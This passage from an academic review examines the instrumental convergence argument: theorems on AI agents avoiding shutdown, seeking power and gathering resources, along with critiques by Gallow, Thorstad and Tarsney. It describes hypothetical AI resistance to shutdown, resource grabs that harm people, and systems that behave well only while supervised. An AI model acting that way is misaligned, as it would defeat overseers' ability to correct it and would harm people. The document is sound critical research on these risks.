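With a maximum of ten rounds, a resolute chooser has eleven plans, from never pulling the trigger to pulling it ten times. Only one starts with the safe option. Gallow supposes the agent is equally likely to choose each plan, so it pulls the trigger in the first round with probability 10/11. Averaged over the plans, its chance of dying is about 53%. Gallow says a sophisticated chooser is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option, but still favours pulling the trigger.

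The example exposes a gap in the argument, although it is artificial because it treats surviving three rounds and surviving four as outcomes that an agent might value very differently. Pulling the trigger makes survival less likely but leaves the agent more choices if it survives. Turner and colleagues' shutdown result doesn't cover this case, because it shows that avoiding certain shutdown is better for most goals, not that avoiding a risk of shutdown is. Option-maximising agents can take similar risks, as the maximum occupancy agents did when they spent time where the cart's controls were unreliable.

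Gallow is equally doubtful about resources. Like Thorstad, he points out that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time if it stopped to gather resources. Gallow argues that being very capable wouldn't necessarily make such drawbacks trivial, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. Anyone who assumes that the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

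He also questions whether these biases would turn an agent against people. An agent might have more choices without humans if they could threaten its existence, but it might also have fewer, because other agents constantly create situations in which it must decide what to do. A world without people might be more predictable, but nobody could be sure how people would respond to an attempt to get rid of them.

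Finally, Gallow warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. The warning is fair for decisions with many possible actions. It matters less when the agent has only two, such as allowing a shutdown or preventing it, because the more likely one then has a probability above one half.

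### Objections to Gallow's argument

Gallow defended the same conclusions in *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft that he posted online for comment. One reader objected that the draft included no actions like acquiring resources or improving technology, so it couldn't rule out that agents would favour them. The reader proposed a test case in which a thousand numbers describe the world and the agent has a million steps to change them. Early on, the agent can develop technology that makes its later changes larger. The reader expected agents with almost any random goal to develop the technology first.

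Gallow answered that he had set out to prove things about every decision, not about one model. In the reader's example, he said, more plans might begin with the technology if it led to more choices, but those plans might also be less predictable. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

The reader then made a more precise objection. Gallow had proved that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, but the argument about resources concerns the first step that many plans share. In Take or Wait, the plan to take the first prize and the plan to take the second are equally likely to be better, yet waiting on the first day is best nine times out of ten, because nine of the ten plans begin that way. The reader is right, and Gallow's own analysis of Take or Wait depends on this point. It is still disputed whether acquiring resources is like waiting for more prizes.

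The reader suggested a test in which the world is fully predictable and the agent has the same number of actions with or without the technology. The technology would only let each later action change a number by 0.1 instead of 0.01. Neither of the biases Gallow had mentioned would then apply.

The answer depends on Gallow's assumption that the values of different histories are unrelated. If they are, the agent is no more likely to start with the technology than with anything else, because the same number of plans follow each first step and each plan is equally likely to be the best. But if similar histories have similar values, an agent that can make only small changes has to choose between futures it values almost equally, and larger changes would let it reach futures whose values differ more. The best of ten outcomes that always have the same value is worth 1/2 on average, the same as a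 single outcome, while the best of two unrelated outcomes is worth 2/3.

Other readers criticised this assumption because an agent that values one world highly would probably value a nearly identical world about as much. Their criticism weakens Gallow's case that random goals don't favour resources. It also weakens any argument based on counting similar outcomes separately, including the argument that shutdown has a one in ten chance of being best. If the nine other states were nearly identical, shutdown would be best for about half of all goals.

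Gallow replied that he had tried to be charitable to the thesis by choosing the most natural way to spread probabilities over desires, and he invited critics to say what they would use instead. One commenter answered that the only non-arbitrary choice is the range of goals that actual training methods produce. Gallow had acknowledged a similar worry at the start of his draft, agreeing that an AI trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than something random. He set the worry aside for the sake of argument, but he concluded that researchers need to study what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

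## Do the theorems tell us how real agents will behave?

The theorems behind the derived version of the argument, like Gallow's results, are about what most goals would lead an agent to do. But real agents get their goals, if they have any, from developers and training. So a claim that is true of most possible goals could still be false of nearly every agent that anyone builds. The direct version doesn't have this problem, because an option-maximising agent keeps its options open regardless of what other goals would lead it to do.

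### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad objects that the theorems mostly concern avoiding shutdown, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that it will pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would make an agent hard to stop if it were already trying to disempower people, but it doesn't explain why the agent would try.

The theorems show that agents tend to move to states with high POWER, but POWER is only the ability to achieve goals. As Thorstad points out, an agent could want that ability in order to save the whales. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

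The objection refutes the claim that the theorems prove AI will disempower humanity. The theorems don't measure how much an agent would sacrifice to stay switched on. But resistance to shutdown could be a serious problem even in an agent with no intention of disempowering humanity, because developers who discover that an agent's goal is slightly wrong need to be able to switch the agent off and correct the goal.

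Thorstad also doubts that capable agents would be so single-minded. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It rejected the tumour plan because of the unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a moral objection, but weaker evidence of how a system would act. Turner (2022) had already argued in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that an AI may know what people want and still not do it.

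### Useful compared with what?

Bostrom's claim that resources help with most goals depends on what it means for an act to help. Philosophers call this "promoting" a goal, and the natural definition is that the act makes the goal more likely to be achieved. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what that likelihood should be compared with.

One answer is to compare the chance of achieving the goal just before and just after the act. Suppose an academic who wants tenure has an 88% chance of deciding to publish regularly, which would give her a 95% chance of tenure. She has a 10% chance of deciding to publish sporadically, which would give her a 75% chance, and a 2% chance of deciding not to publish, which would give her a 0.1% chance. Before she decides, her chance of tenure is about 91%. Deciding to publish sporadically lowers it to 75%, so by this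 definition it works against getting tenure, even though not publishing would be far worse.

Comparing an act with doing nothing also fails. Doing nothing is sometimes the best way to get what you want, but the comparison can't show that, because it would compare doing nothing with itself.

Sharadin favours an account on which an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Likewise, "gathering resources promotes most goals" is incomplete until we say what else the agent could do. Buying a second laboratory helps to cure cancer compared with sitting idle, but it may not help compared with running the next experiment in the laboratory one already has. Sharadin concludes that neither this account nor a rival, "fit-based" account supports the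 claim that almost any goal gives a superintelligent agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

This is a bigger problem for the argument about resources than for the argument about survival. The obvious alternative to shutdown is staying on, and the 2021 theorems compare ending up shut down with ending up anywhere else. But anyone who predicts that an agent will seize a power station has to show that, for most goals, doing so is better than everything else the agent could do.

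### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection uses the counting of options against the theorems. Suppose we replace the robot's pit with Dreamland, a large network of states that each stand for a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. The robot can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland.

If Dreamland has 94 states, the robot can settle in 100 places: those 94, two in the closet and four in the hall. If each place is equally likely to give the most reward, and the robot gives enough weight to the distant future, entering Dreamland is best for 94% of goals. The pit with ten landing places was a smaller example of the same thing. Thorstad uses Turner and colleagues' own reasoning to get his result for every discount rate, which works because a large enough Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere.

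Anyone who counts options now faces a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy remedy: we could teach agents about Dreamland, and most of them would go there and count sheep. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are similar and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but thinks it gives up on counting options. If 94 similar states can matter no more than one, we can't learn much about an agent's attitude to shutdown from a model that represents shutdown as one state.

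Turner himself had attached a condition of this kind to the shutdown result. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post explaining the theorems, he wrote that the result holds "if we represent hard shutdown as a single terminal state". This condition needs a justification, and there are two good candidates.

Most goals concern some features of the world and ignore the rest. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses goals like this in its analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The reward depends only on which items the player is carrying, such as keys and swords. Two screens that show the same items give the same reward, so adding a thousand empty rooms to the temple would make no difference.

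If the robot's goals are like this, and Dreamland's 94 states don't differ in anything those goals concern, we should count the states as one outcome. Dreamland is then best for one goal in seven, as the pit originally was, provided that the other six places differ in ways that matter to the robot. So we can still count options if we first decide which differences matter. But that requires information about the agent's goals, and the theorems were appealing because they didn't need any.

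The other justification is that a realistic model would include copies of Dreamland's states outside Dreamland. A real Dreamland would be software running on a computer. An agent that stayed outside could usually run the same software and do other things as well, so it would have more options than an agent inside. Tarsney's argument about survival has the same form, since an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing. Dreamland might still attract agents if it offered something they couldn't get anywhere else, but then its size would be irrelevant.

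### An agent whose values favour shutdown

When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting the ways of rearranging rewards among states. Thorstad's third objection is that these rearrangements reveal little about the agent we actually have.

In his example, an agent can shut itself down, enter the left room or enter the right room. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two inner states. The agent can stay in either inner state of the right room, but in only one inner state of the left room. The top row of the table shows its values.

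| | Shutdown | Start | Left room | Right room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own values | 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Shut down |
| After swapping the 3 with a value on the right | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Go right |
| After swapping the 3 with a value on the left | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Go left |

An agent that maximises its average reward per step can get 3 from shutdown, 2 on the left and 1 on the right, so it shuts itself down. These eight numbers can be arranged in 1,680 different ways, and shutdown is strictly the best choice in only 321 of them, or about one in five.

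Thorstad accepts that most arrangements favour staying on, but the agent in the top row acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have had those values instead. He imagines a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob, blackmail or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Eighteen of the 24 arrangements of these numbers put a crime first, but that doesn't mean the person had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal.

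In a 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, so they show at most that designers should use some judgement.

He is right that rearrangements are a poor guide to an agent whose values we know. The theorems are more useful when we don't know an agent's values, and we then have to ask how those values came about. We know from long experience that ordinary upbringings rarely produce people who prefer murder to helping. We have no such experience with agents much more capable than today's. The odds also don't need to be high to justify concern. As Tarsney writes, a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

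### When can we rank situations by power?

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Thorstad and Gallow. He agrees that the existing theorems make quite specific assumptions, for example that an agent adds up rewards over time, and asks what we can predict without those assumptions.

In Tarsney's framework, an agent in a given situation chooses among lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. It picks the lottery with the best average result, given its goals. Tarsney generates those goals at random and makes few assumptions about how: no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable, any range of goals has some chance of coming up, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

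He then compares pairs of situations. In the simplest case, one situation offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the situation with more lotteries, but not certain to, because the extra lotteries may be useless to it.

In a stronger case, one situation lets an agent take any lottery available in another and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Money might have this effect if it improved the agent's chances at whatever it tried. An agent with random goals is then practically certain to choose the first situation, and will run at least a small risk to reach it.

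Comparisons become less informative when the two situations offer different outcomes. Suppose one action leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the names of A and B, the first action's lottery becomes one of the second action's two, so the second action seems to give more power. But an agent that prefers A to B will take the first action and an agent that prefers B to A will take the second, so if goals are chosen at random, each action is best equally often.

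In some cases, we can't rank two options without knowing more about the agent. Suppose there are ten outcomes and the agent can acquire one of two powers. With a veto, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. With a boost, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. The table shows the best average result for two kinds of agent.

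| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easily pleased agent prefers the veto because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the boost because it wants the one good outcome. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

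The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such power would let it choose any lottery over outcomes, including every lottery it could have chosen with less power. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it. But Tarsney's results predict little where even the most powerful have strong rivals, because seeking power is then risky and requires people to give up other things they want, such as a quiet private life.

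So the derived version's firmest predictions are about agents far more powerful than any we can observe. Even those predictions assume that we know nothing about the agent's goals. Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents' goals will be close to random, and he allows that they might predictably include values that discourage seeking power.

### Agents that don't make the best choice

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left trained agents to future work. Turner and Tadepalli showed that similar results hold without optimality if the agent's way of making decisions is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

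In the theorems' simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. The settings are the values of the three outcomes, for instance 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. With these settings, an agent that picks the most valuable outcome chooses death. Swapping death's value with the cherry's makes the agent choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes the agent choose the apple. Of the six ways to arrange the values, two lead to death and four to survival. The same is true of an agent that always picks the outcome it values least. An agent that ignores the values and picks at random survives two times out of three.

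The general theorem covers any number of such swaps. If every setting that leads to death has *n* rearrangements that lead to survival, with no rearrangement counted twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as lead to death. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that chooses death whatever its settings, because no rearrangement of them leads to survival.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because developers want methods that can train agents for many different tasks. DQN, an early method for training game-playing agents, wasn't good enough at exploring to get out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward for items elsewhere could make it leave. Suppose that another method can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword,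 the agent stays for the key, and if we swap their values, it leaves for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that most reward settings will eventually produce agents that seek power.

The theorems' key assumption is that changing the agent's settings redirects it between outcomes, not just between immediate actions. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that every action except going down is fatal. If the settings assign a value to each action, most settings will lead the agent to choose a fatal one.

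The theorem covers far more kinds of agent than the 2021 results. But "most settings" still includes many that no developer would choose, so Thorstad's objection to rearranging rewards applies here too.

### What training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals that fit an agent's training. A goal fits if everything the agent did in training was the best way to pursue it. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

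Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or do something else but can't return to any state it saw in training. Its training therefore doesn't limit the values its goal assigns to the states it can reach, so we can rearrange those values and the goal will be just as consistent with the training.

Suppose shutdown is best under some goal, and we swap the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent gets the value of shutdown only once but can get the other state's value repeatedly, so staying on is best under the new goal. If there are *n* such states, staying on is best for at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals, ignoring ties. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. A state qualifies if the agent's visits to it add up to more than one after discounting. For example, if the agent arrives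 on its tenth step and can then stay, the state qualifies when the discount factor γ is above about 0.82.

The result also requires that no state has a negative value. If every state has a value of −1 and γ is 0.9, shutting down gives the agent a total of −1 and carrying on gives it −10, so it should shut down at once. This case is realistic, because programmers often give an agent a small penalty for every step so that it will finish quickly.

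The key assumption is that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit the training data. The CoinRun agent doesn't match this assumption well, because going to the end of the level was a natural extension of what it had done before, whereas most goals that fit its training would have sent it to some arbitrary place in the new levels. Training seems to influence behaviour even in situations it didn't cover, which could make an agent either more or less likely to resist shutdown. An agent that always accepted interruptions in training might go on accepting them, while one that learned to overcome every obstacle might treat shutdown as another obstacle to overcome.

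*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could favour goals that lead to power-seeking. A system with such goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals behind it. If so, assuming that goals are chosen at random would understate the danger. But the argument applies only to systems that already have such goals and know when supervisors will penalise them.

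### Rewards are not goals

Turner's own view of the 2021 theorems changed. In his 2022 thesis, he predicted that a very intelligent AI would have reason to seize control of the world under most goals that anyone could formally specify. He had already expressed doubts in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, where he called maximising an objective an unnatural way to think about how to get the properties we want from advanced AI. In May 2023, he added a note to his blog post about the theorems, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

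He complained mainly that the post gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In the theorems, a reward function is the agent's goal. In training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust a neural network, making some behaviours more likely and others less likely. The trained network may pursue something other than reward, just as someone praised for practising the piano may come to love music and not care about praise. So even if most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that most of them would train an agent to avoid it.

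Turner didn't withdraw the mathematics, and in his note he recommends his work with Tadepalli as more realistic about rewards. The theorems could still apply to an agent that had learned a goal of its own and planned how to achieve it. But someone would first have to show that training produces such agents.

The theorems might not tell us how real agents will behave. Thorstad notes that many arguments for convergence assume that artificial agents have goals and maximise them, which isn't obviously true. The usual defence of this assumption is that agents that didn't maximise could be exploited. For example, an agent that preferred tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink it started with and less money. On this view, training should remove such inconsistencies. Tarsney is sceptical of this defence, although his own results assume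 that agents maximise. Training can remove an inconsistency only if the inconsistency makes the agent do worse on its training tasks, and few tasks involve a trader who exploits circular preferences.

Turner and Tadepalli's work partly answers this objection, since even an agent that chooses at random will usually avoid death if most outcomes involve surviving. But their theorem requires that changing an agent's settings can change whether it survives. If developers could train an agent to accept shutdown whatever its task, changing the task would affect what the agent did while running, but not whether it let people switch it off. The theorem wouldn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to the agent that chooses death whatever its settings.

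## Do more options mean more money, resources and power?

An agent could resist being switched off without wanting more resources. The theorems for the derived version mostly concern shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would also gather resources, and Gallow denies that random goals favour it. The claim about resources therefore needs its own argument. It is much stronger for some agents than for others, and strongest for an agent that can never finish its goal, can gather resources easily and faces no threat from anyone who objects.

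### A chess robot with a use for money

Omohundro's chess robot has the goal of winning as many games as possible against good players. It resists being unplugged because an unplugged robot wins no games. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that it would also want computers and money. A faster computer would let it look further ahead, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Since the goal gives no weight to law or property, Omohundro concludes that it motivates the robot to break into computers and rob banks. The robot would also hurry, because getting a resource sooner gives it more time to use it, and because whoever arrives first can keep others out.

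This is an argument for the derived version. It shows convincingly what would be useful to the robot, but less convincingly that the robot would rob a bank. If it did, the police might take its computer, and it could then win no more games on it. Omohundro lists ways to get what others have, from trade to murder, and the goal alone doesn't determine which works best.

Gathering resources also takes away from using them well. Omohundro argues that a rational system would divide its resources so that a little more would do the same amount of good in every part of the system. By the same reasoning, the robot should stop collecting computers when the lost time or added risk of getting another would lose it more wins than the computer would add.

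### When would an agent leave a region alone?

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's reasoning into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Resources include energy, matter and technology. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up the values and picks the plan with the highest total.

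Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if every step gives back the resources it used and at least one step produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which eventually repay the energy that went into making them. (Strictly, the panels fit the definition only if the model treats making them and earning back the energy as a single step.)

Their main theorem is about a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. Suppose a cheap lunch there would provide the resources for a plan elsewhere, and that plan is better than anything the agent could do without the region's resources. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region, because any plan that takes none is worse than the one the cheap lunch makes possible. Another theorem shows that an agent that does care about the region will still take resources from it if the agent gains more elsewhere than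 it could possibly lose there.

An agent in this model therefore has a reason to leave a region alone if taking its resources would use up more than the agent would gain, if it has no use for them, or if it values the region as it is. Plentiful resources elsewhere do not give it such a reason. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that powerful agents would ignore humanity because the rest of the universe has so many resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent that could mine the asteroids might mine the Earth as well. A square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about a hundred million joules.

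They illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn any 0 or 1, which turns it into a useless X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may care more about some regions than others. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. People live in the first and like it as it is. A 1 in the second is worth one point to the agent.

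| | People's region | Other region | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0110 | 0000 | |
| A 1 in the people's region is worth nothing | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| A 1 in the people's region is worth two points | 1111 | XXX1 | 9 |

If the agent doesn't care about the people's region, it burns everything there. If it cares more about that region than the other, it fills the region with 1s, which the people didn't want either. If it had left the people alone, it would have scored 2 in the first case and 6 in the second.

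The model makes gathering resources look easier than it is. Only the final state counts, so delay doesn't matter, and the model can't represent Gallow's agent that wants to deliver milk as soon as possible. The agent can act in every region at once. Extra resources never hinder it, because it can always leave them unused. Nobody resists the agent, except to the extent that its predictions about a region already include what the inhabitants will do.

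Thorstad finds the theorems correct but unsurprising. He writes that we already knew agents that "care not a fig for humanity" wouldn't treat it well. The theorem about agents that do care is about trade-offs. Philosophers have long debated when it is right to take from some to benefit others, and they have proposed many limits, including rules against certain acts and extra weight for the worst off. Thorstad asks why a superintelligent agent couldn't follow one of these limits. He describes the model as adding up value over time, when it counts only the final state, but his objections don't depend on this difference.

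Thorstad adds that designers choose how much the agent cares about each region, so they could give the human region a large weight and the agent would bring resources into it. In the toy world, however, a large weight gave the people a region full of 1s, so designers would also have to make the agent value what people value there. Thorstad also suggests having the agent estimate how likely people are to judge an act morally acceptable and ignore acts that score too low. This might work, but only by changing the agent's goal. The theorems therefore still hold for agents without such limits, but Thorstad's criticism shows that they don't establish how many agents will lack them.

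### Why undecided people save

The derived version is plausible partly because people save money before they know what they will spend it on. Economists can explain precisely why this makes sense.

In *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), the economist Tjalling Koopmans tried to describe a person who wants to remain free to change their mind. He returned to the subject at a Vatican conference, whose proceedings were published as *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, and spoke of someone who accepts less now to "leave open more doors in the future". For example, a planner who doesn't yet know which goods the country will need might buy machines that can make many kinds, even though specialised machines would be cheaper if the planner did know. Koopmans thought the idea was important but difficult to formalise.

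Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. The person never prefers a shorter menu to a longer one that includes it, and may like two menus combined better than either alone. Kreps also assumed that if adding certain items to a menu doesn't make it better, adding them to a longer version of that menu doesn't either. He proved that such a person acts as if they were unsure of their future tastes and valued a menu by adding up the value of its best item under each taste they might have.

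Money keeps options open. Suppose a woman's sister has an even chance of falling ill next month. If her sister falls ill, the woman will want to visit her by train. Otherwise, she would rather go to a concert. She can have a train voucher or a concert voucher now, or enough cash to buy either ticket later.

| | Sister ill | Sister well | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train voucher | 3 | 1 | 2 |
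| Concert voucher | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cash | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Cash is worth half a point more than the better voucher, so she should be willing to give up as much as half a point for it. If the cash could also buy an opera ticket that she would never choose, it would be worth no more. Kreps's method therefore gives no weight to trivial options, whereas a plain count includes them.

The half point comes entirely from what she expects to find out. If she already knew how her sister would be, the right voucher would be as good as cash. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) generalizes this link by relating the value of flexibility to how much information someone expects to receive. The paper uses it to explain why people hold cash and put off investments they can't undo.

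An artificial agent with a fixed goal knows what it will want, but it can still be unsure about the world. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, knows that it wants to win but may not know which of its parts will break next, so it has a reason to keep money instead of spare parts. The analogy with saving therefore works for the derived version when an agent expects to learn something useful before it has to spend, but not when the agent already knows what it needs and should buy it. The analogy can also fail for people who prefer to limit their own options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's approach to cover them.

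### What people want power for

Power differs from money because it usually means getting other people to do what you want. People might seek it to escape others' control, which would fit an argument about keeping options open. Or they might enjoy ruling over others, a desire a machine wouldn't necessarily share.

In 2016 the psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues reported nine studies from Europe, the United States and India that favour the first explanation. People who experienced power as freedom from others' influence wanted more of it, while the experience of influencing others did not predict a desire for power. Gaining freedom also satisfied that desire, but gaining influence did not. *Power and Choice* similarly proposes that power and choice are substitutes because both give people a sense of control over their lives, so people who lack one will want more of the other.

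Power over others may be a poor way to gain freedom. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, combined data on about 800 people and found that those with a lot of influence over others did not have more control over their own lives. For example, a manager with a hundred employees can bring about things that nobody could do alone, but she may have less say over how she spends her day. This is a problem for the argument that seeking more options leads to seeking power.

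Another experiment suggests that many people like power over others even when it brings them no freedom. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, gave each of two players $12.30. One of them could spend up to $2 on the right to change what the other received. In one round, for example, spending $1 let her set her partner's payment anywhere between $8.30 and $16.30. Her own payment depended only on how much she spent, so a purely selfish player would never buy power. Only 24% of the players bought it at most once in eleven rounds. Another 28% bought it and used it only to help, 10% used it only to harm, and 37% sometimes helped and sometimes harmed.

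Players often bought a wider range than they needed for the payment they later chose. Many spent just as much when they could change only their partner's score in worthless points. Gidseg concludes that many people value having the choice for its own sake, as an option-maximising agent would. But the stakes were small and players had little else to do in the laboratory, so curiosity may explain some of the purchases.

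The preference for choice also appears when nobody else is involved. In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016), 24 students chose between imaginary casino rooms with two slot machines each. In the first kind of room, both machines usually gave a token of the same colour. In the second, one machine usually gave green and the other usually gave blue. Empowerment is 0 bits in the first kind of room and 0.7 bits in the second. The students preferred the second kind even when all the machines paid equally well. In a repeat with 24 other students, this preference disappeared when a computer would choose the machine for them.

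Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that such control may be valuable in itself, but the experiment also gave the students a practical reason to want it. The tokens sometimes changed in value, always after the students had committed to a room, and only a room with two different machines let them adapt. The students did not clearly prefer a room with identical machines that paid $2.30 a turn to a varied room that paid $1.95 on average, so Mistry and Liljeholm suspect that they gave up money for control. But one machine in the varied room also paid $2.30, so a student who played only that one would have lost nothing.

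The human evidence doesn't transfer directly to machines, because people want some kinds of power for reasons that have little to do with options. In *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives*, Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues separate a wish to coerce others from a wish for admiration and a wish to lead. Admiration may give people more options, but many would want it even if it didn't. Unlike a chess robot, we also inherited our desires from ancestors who survived and had children. Those who gained allies, food and rank probably had more children, so a taste for control that began as a means could have become a desire in its own right.

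An artificial agent without human desires might still act as if it had them. Hibbard lists things that people do because they help with survival and reproduction, such as keeping secrets, seeking respect and trying to be liked, and argues that most would help an artificial agent too. For example, an agent could influence millions of people more easily if they loved it. But he warns against assuming that machines will share every human habit, since some, such as wearing lucky clothes, wouldn't help an agent. We therefore have to ask whether each thing that people want would serve the agent's goal.

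### How strong is the drive?

Even if more options are always better, an extra one may add little value. In the derived version, an agent gains from an extra option only if it is better than all the others. If each option's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a tenth option adds only 1/110 to the expected value of the best. If obtaining each new option uses up 0.01 of value, the agent should stop at nine. If it uses up only 0.0001, the agent should stop at 99.

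The result is different when there is no highest possible value. Suppose values average 1 and follow an exponential distribution, in which most are small and a few are very large. The best of *n* options is then worth, on average,

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

To see why, suppose *n* light bulbs each last one year on average, and an old bulb is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. With all *n* burning, the average wait for the first failure is 1/*n* of a year. The remaining bulbs are as good as new, so the average wait for the next failure is 1/(*n* − 1) of a year, and so on, up to a full year for the last bulb. The sum of these waits is the average life of the longest-lasting bulb.

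| Number of options | Best value, evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Best value, exponential with mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 14.39 |

The values in the exponential column never stop growing, but each tenfold increase in options adds only about 2.3. With a penalty of 0.01 per option, the agent should now collect about a hundred options. With a penalty of 0.0001, it should collect about ten thousand.

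Resources can also multiply options. If each extra tool can be combined with everything the agent already has, it may double the number of things the agent can do. With exponential values, each doubling adds at most 0.69, and the hundredth tool is worth as much as the tenth. With evenly spread values, each doubling roughly halves the gain that remains possible. Both results assume that every combination leads to a distinct outcome, which is rarely true of tools.

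Modest goals resemble the evenly spread case, because beyond some point more resources don't help. A robot that wants to win one match against the local champion soon has all the computing power it can use. Omohundro's argument is about agents whose goals have no such limit, such as a robot that wants to win as many games as possible or a company that wants as much profit as possible.

A modest goal limits an agent only if the agent also weighs the downsides of its actions. Suppose a robot needs one working computer to play its match, and each computer has a 10% chance of failing. With one computer it can play 90% of the time, with two 99% and with three 99.9%. A fourth adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a robot that cares only about the match will take it if doing so has no downside. The "cheap lunches" in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model have no downside either, so any gain,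 however small, is enough for the agent to take them. In practice, another computer takes time to get and may attract attention, so a robot with a match this afternoon has a reason to stop at two.

In the direct version, the agent values options even if it has no use for them. The gains shrink here too. An agent that maximises empowerment gains one bit when it goes from one distinguishable outcome to two, but only 0.15 bits when it goes from nine to ten. However, it has no other goal that could make it pass up a small gain. It stops only when it can already reach everything within its horizon, or when gaining more options would mean losing others.

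### What happens to everyone else's options?

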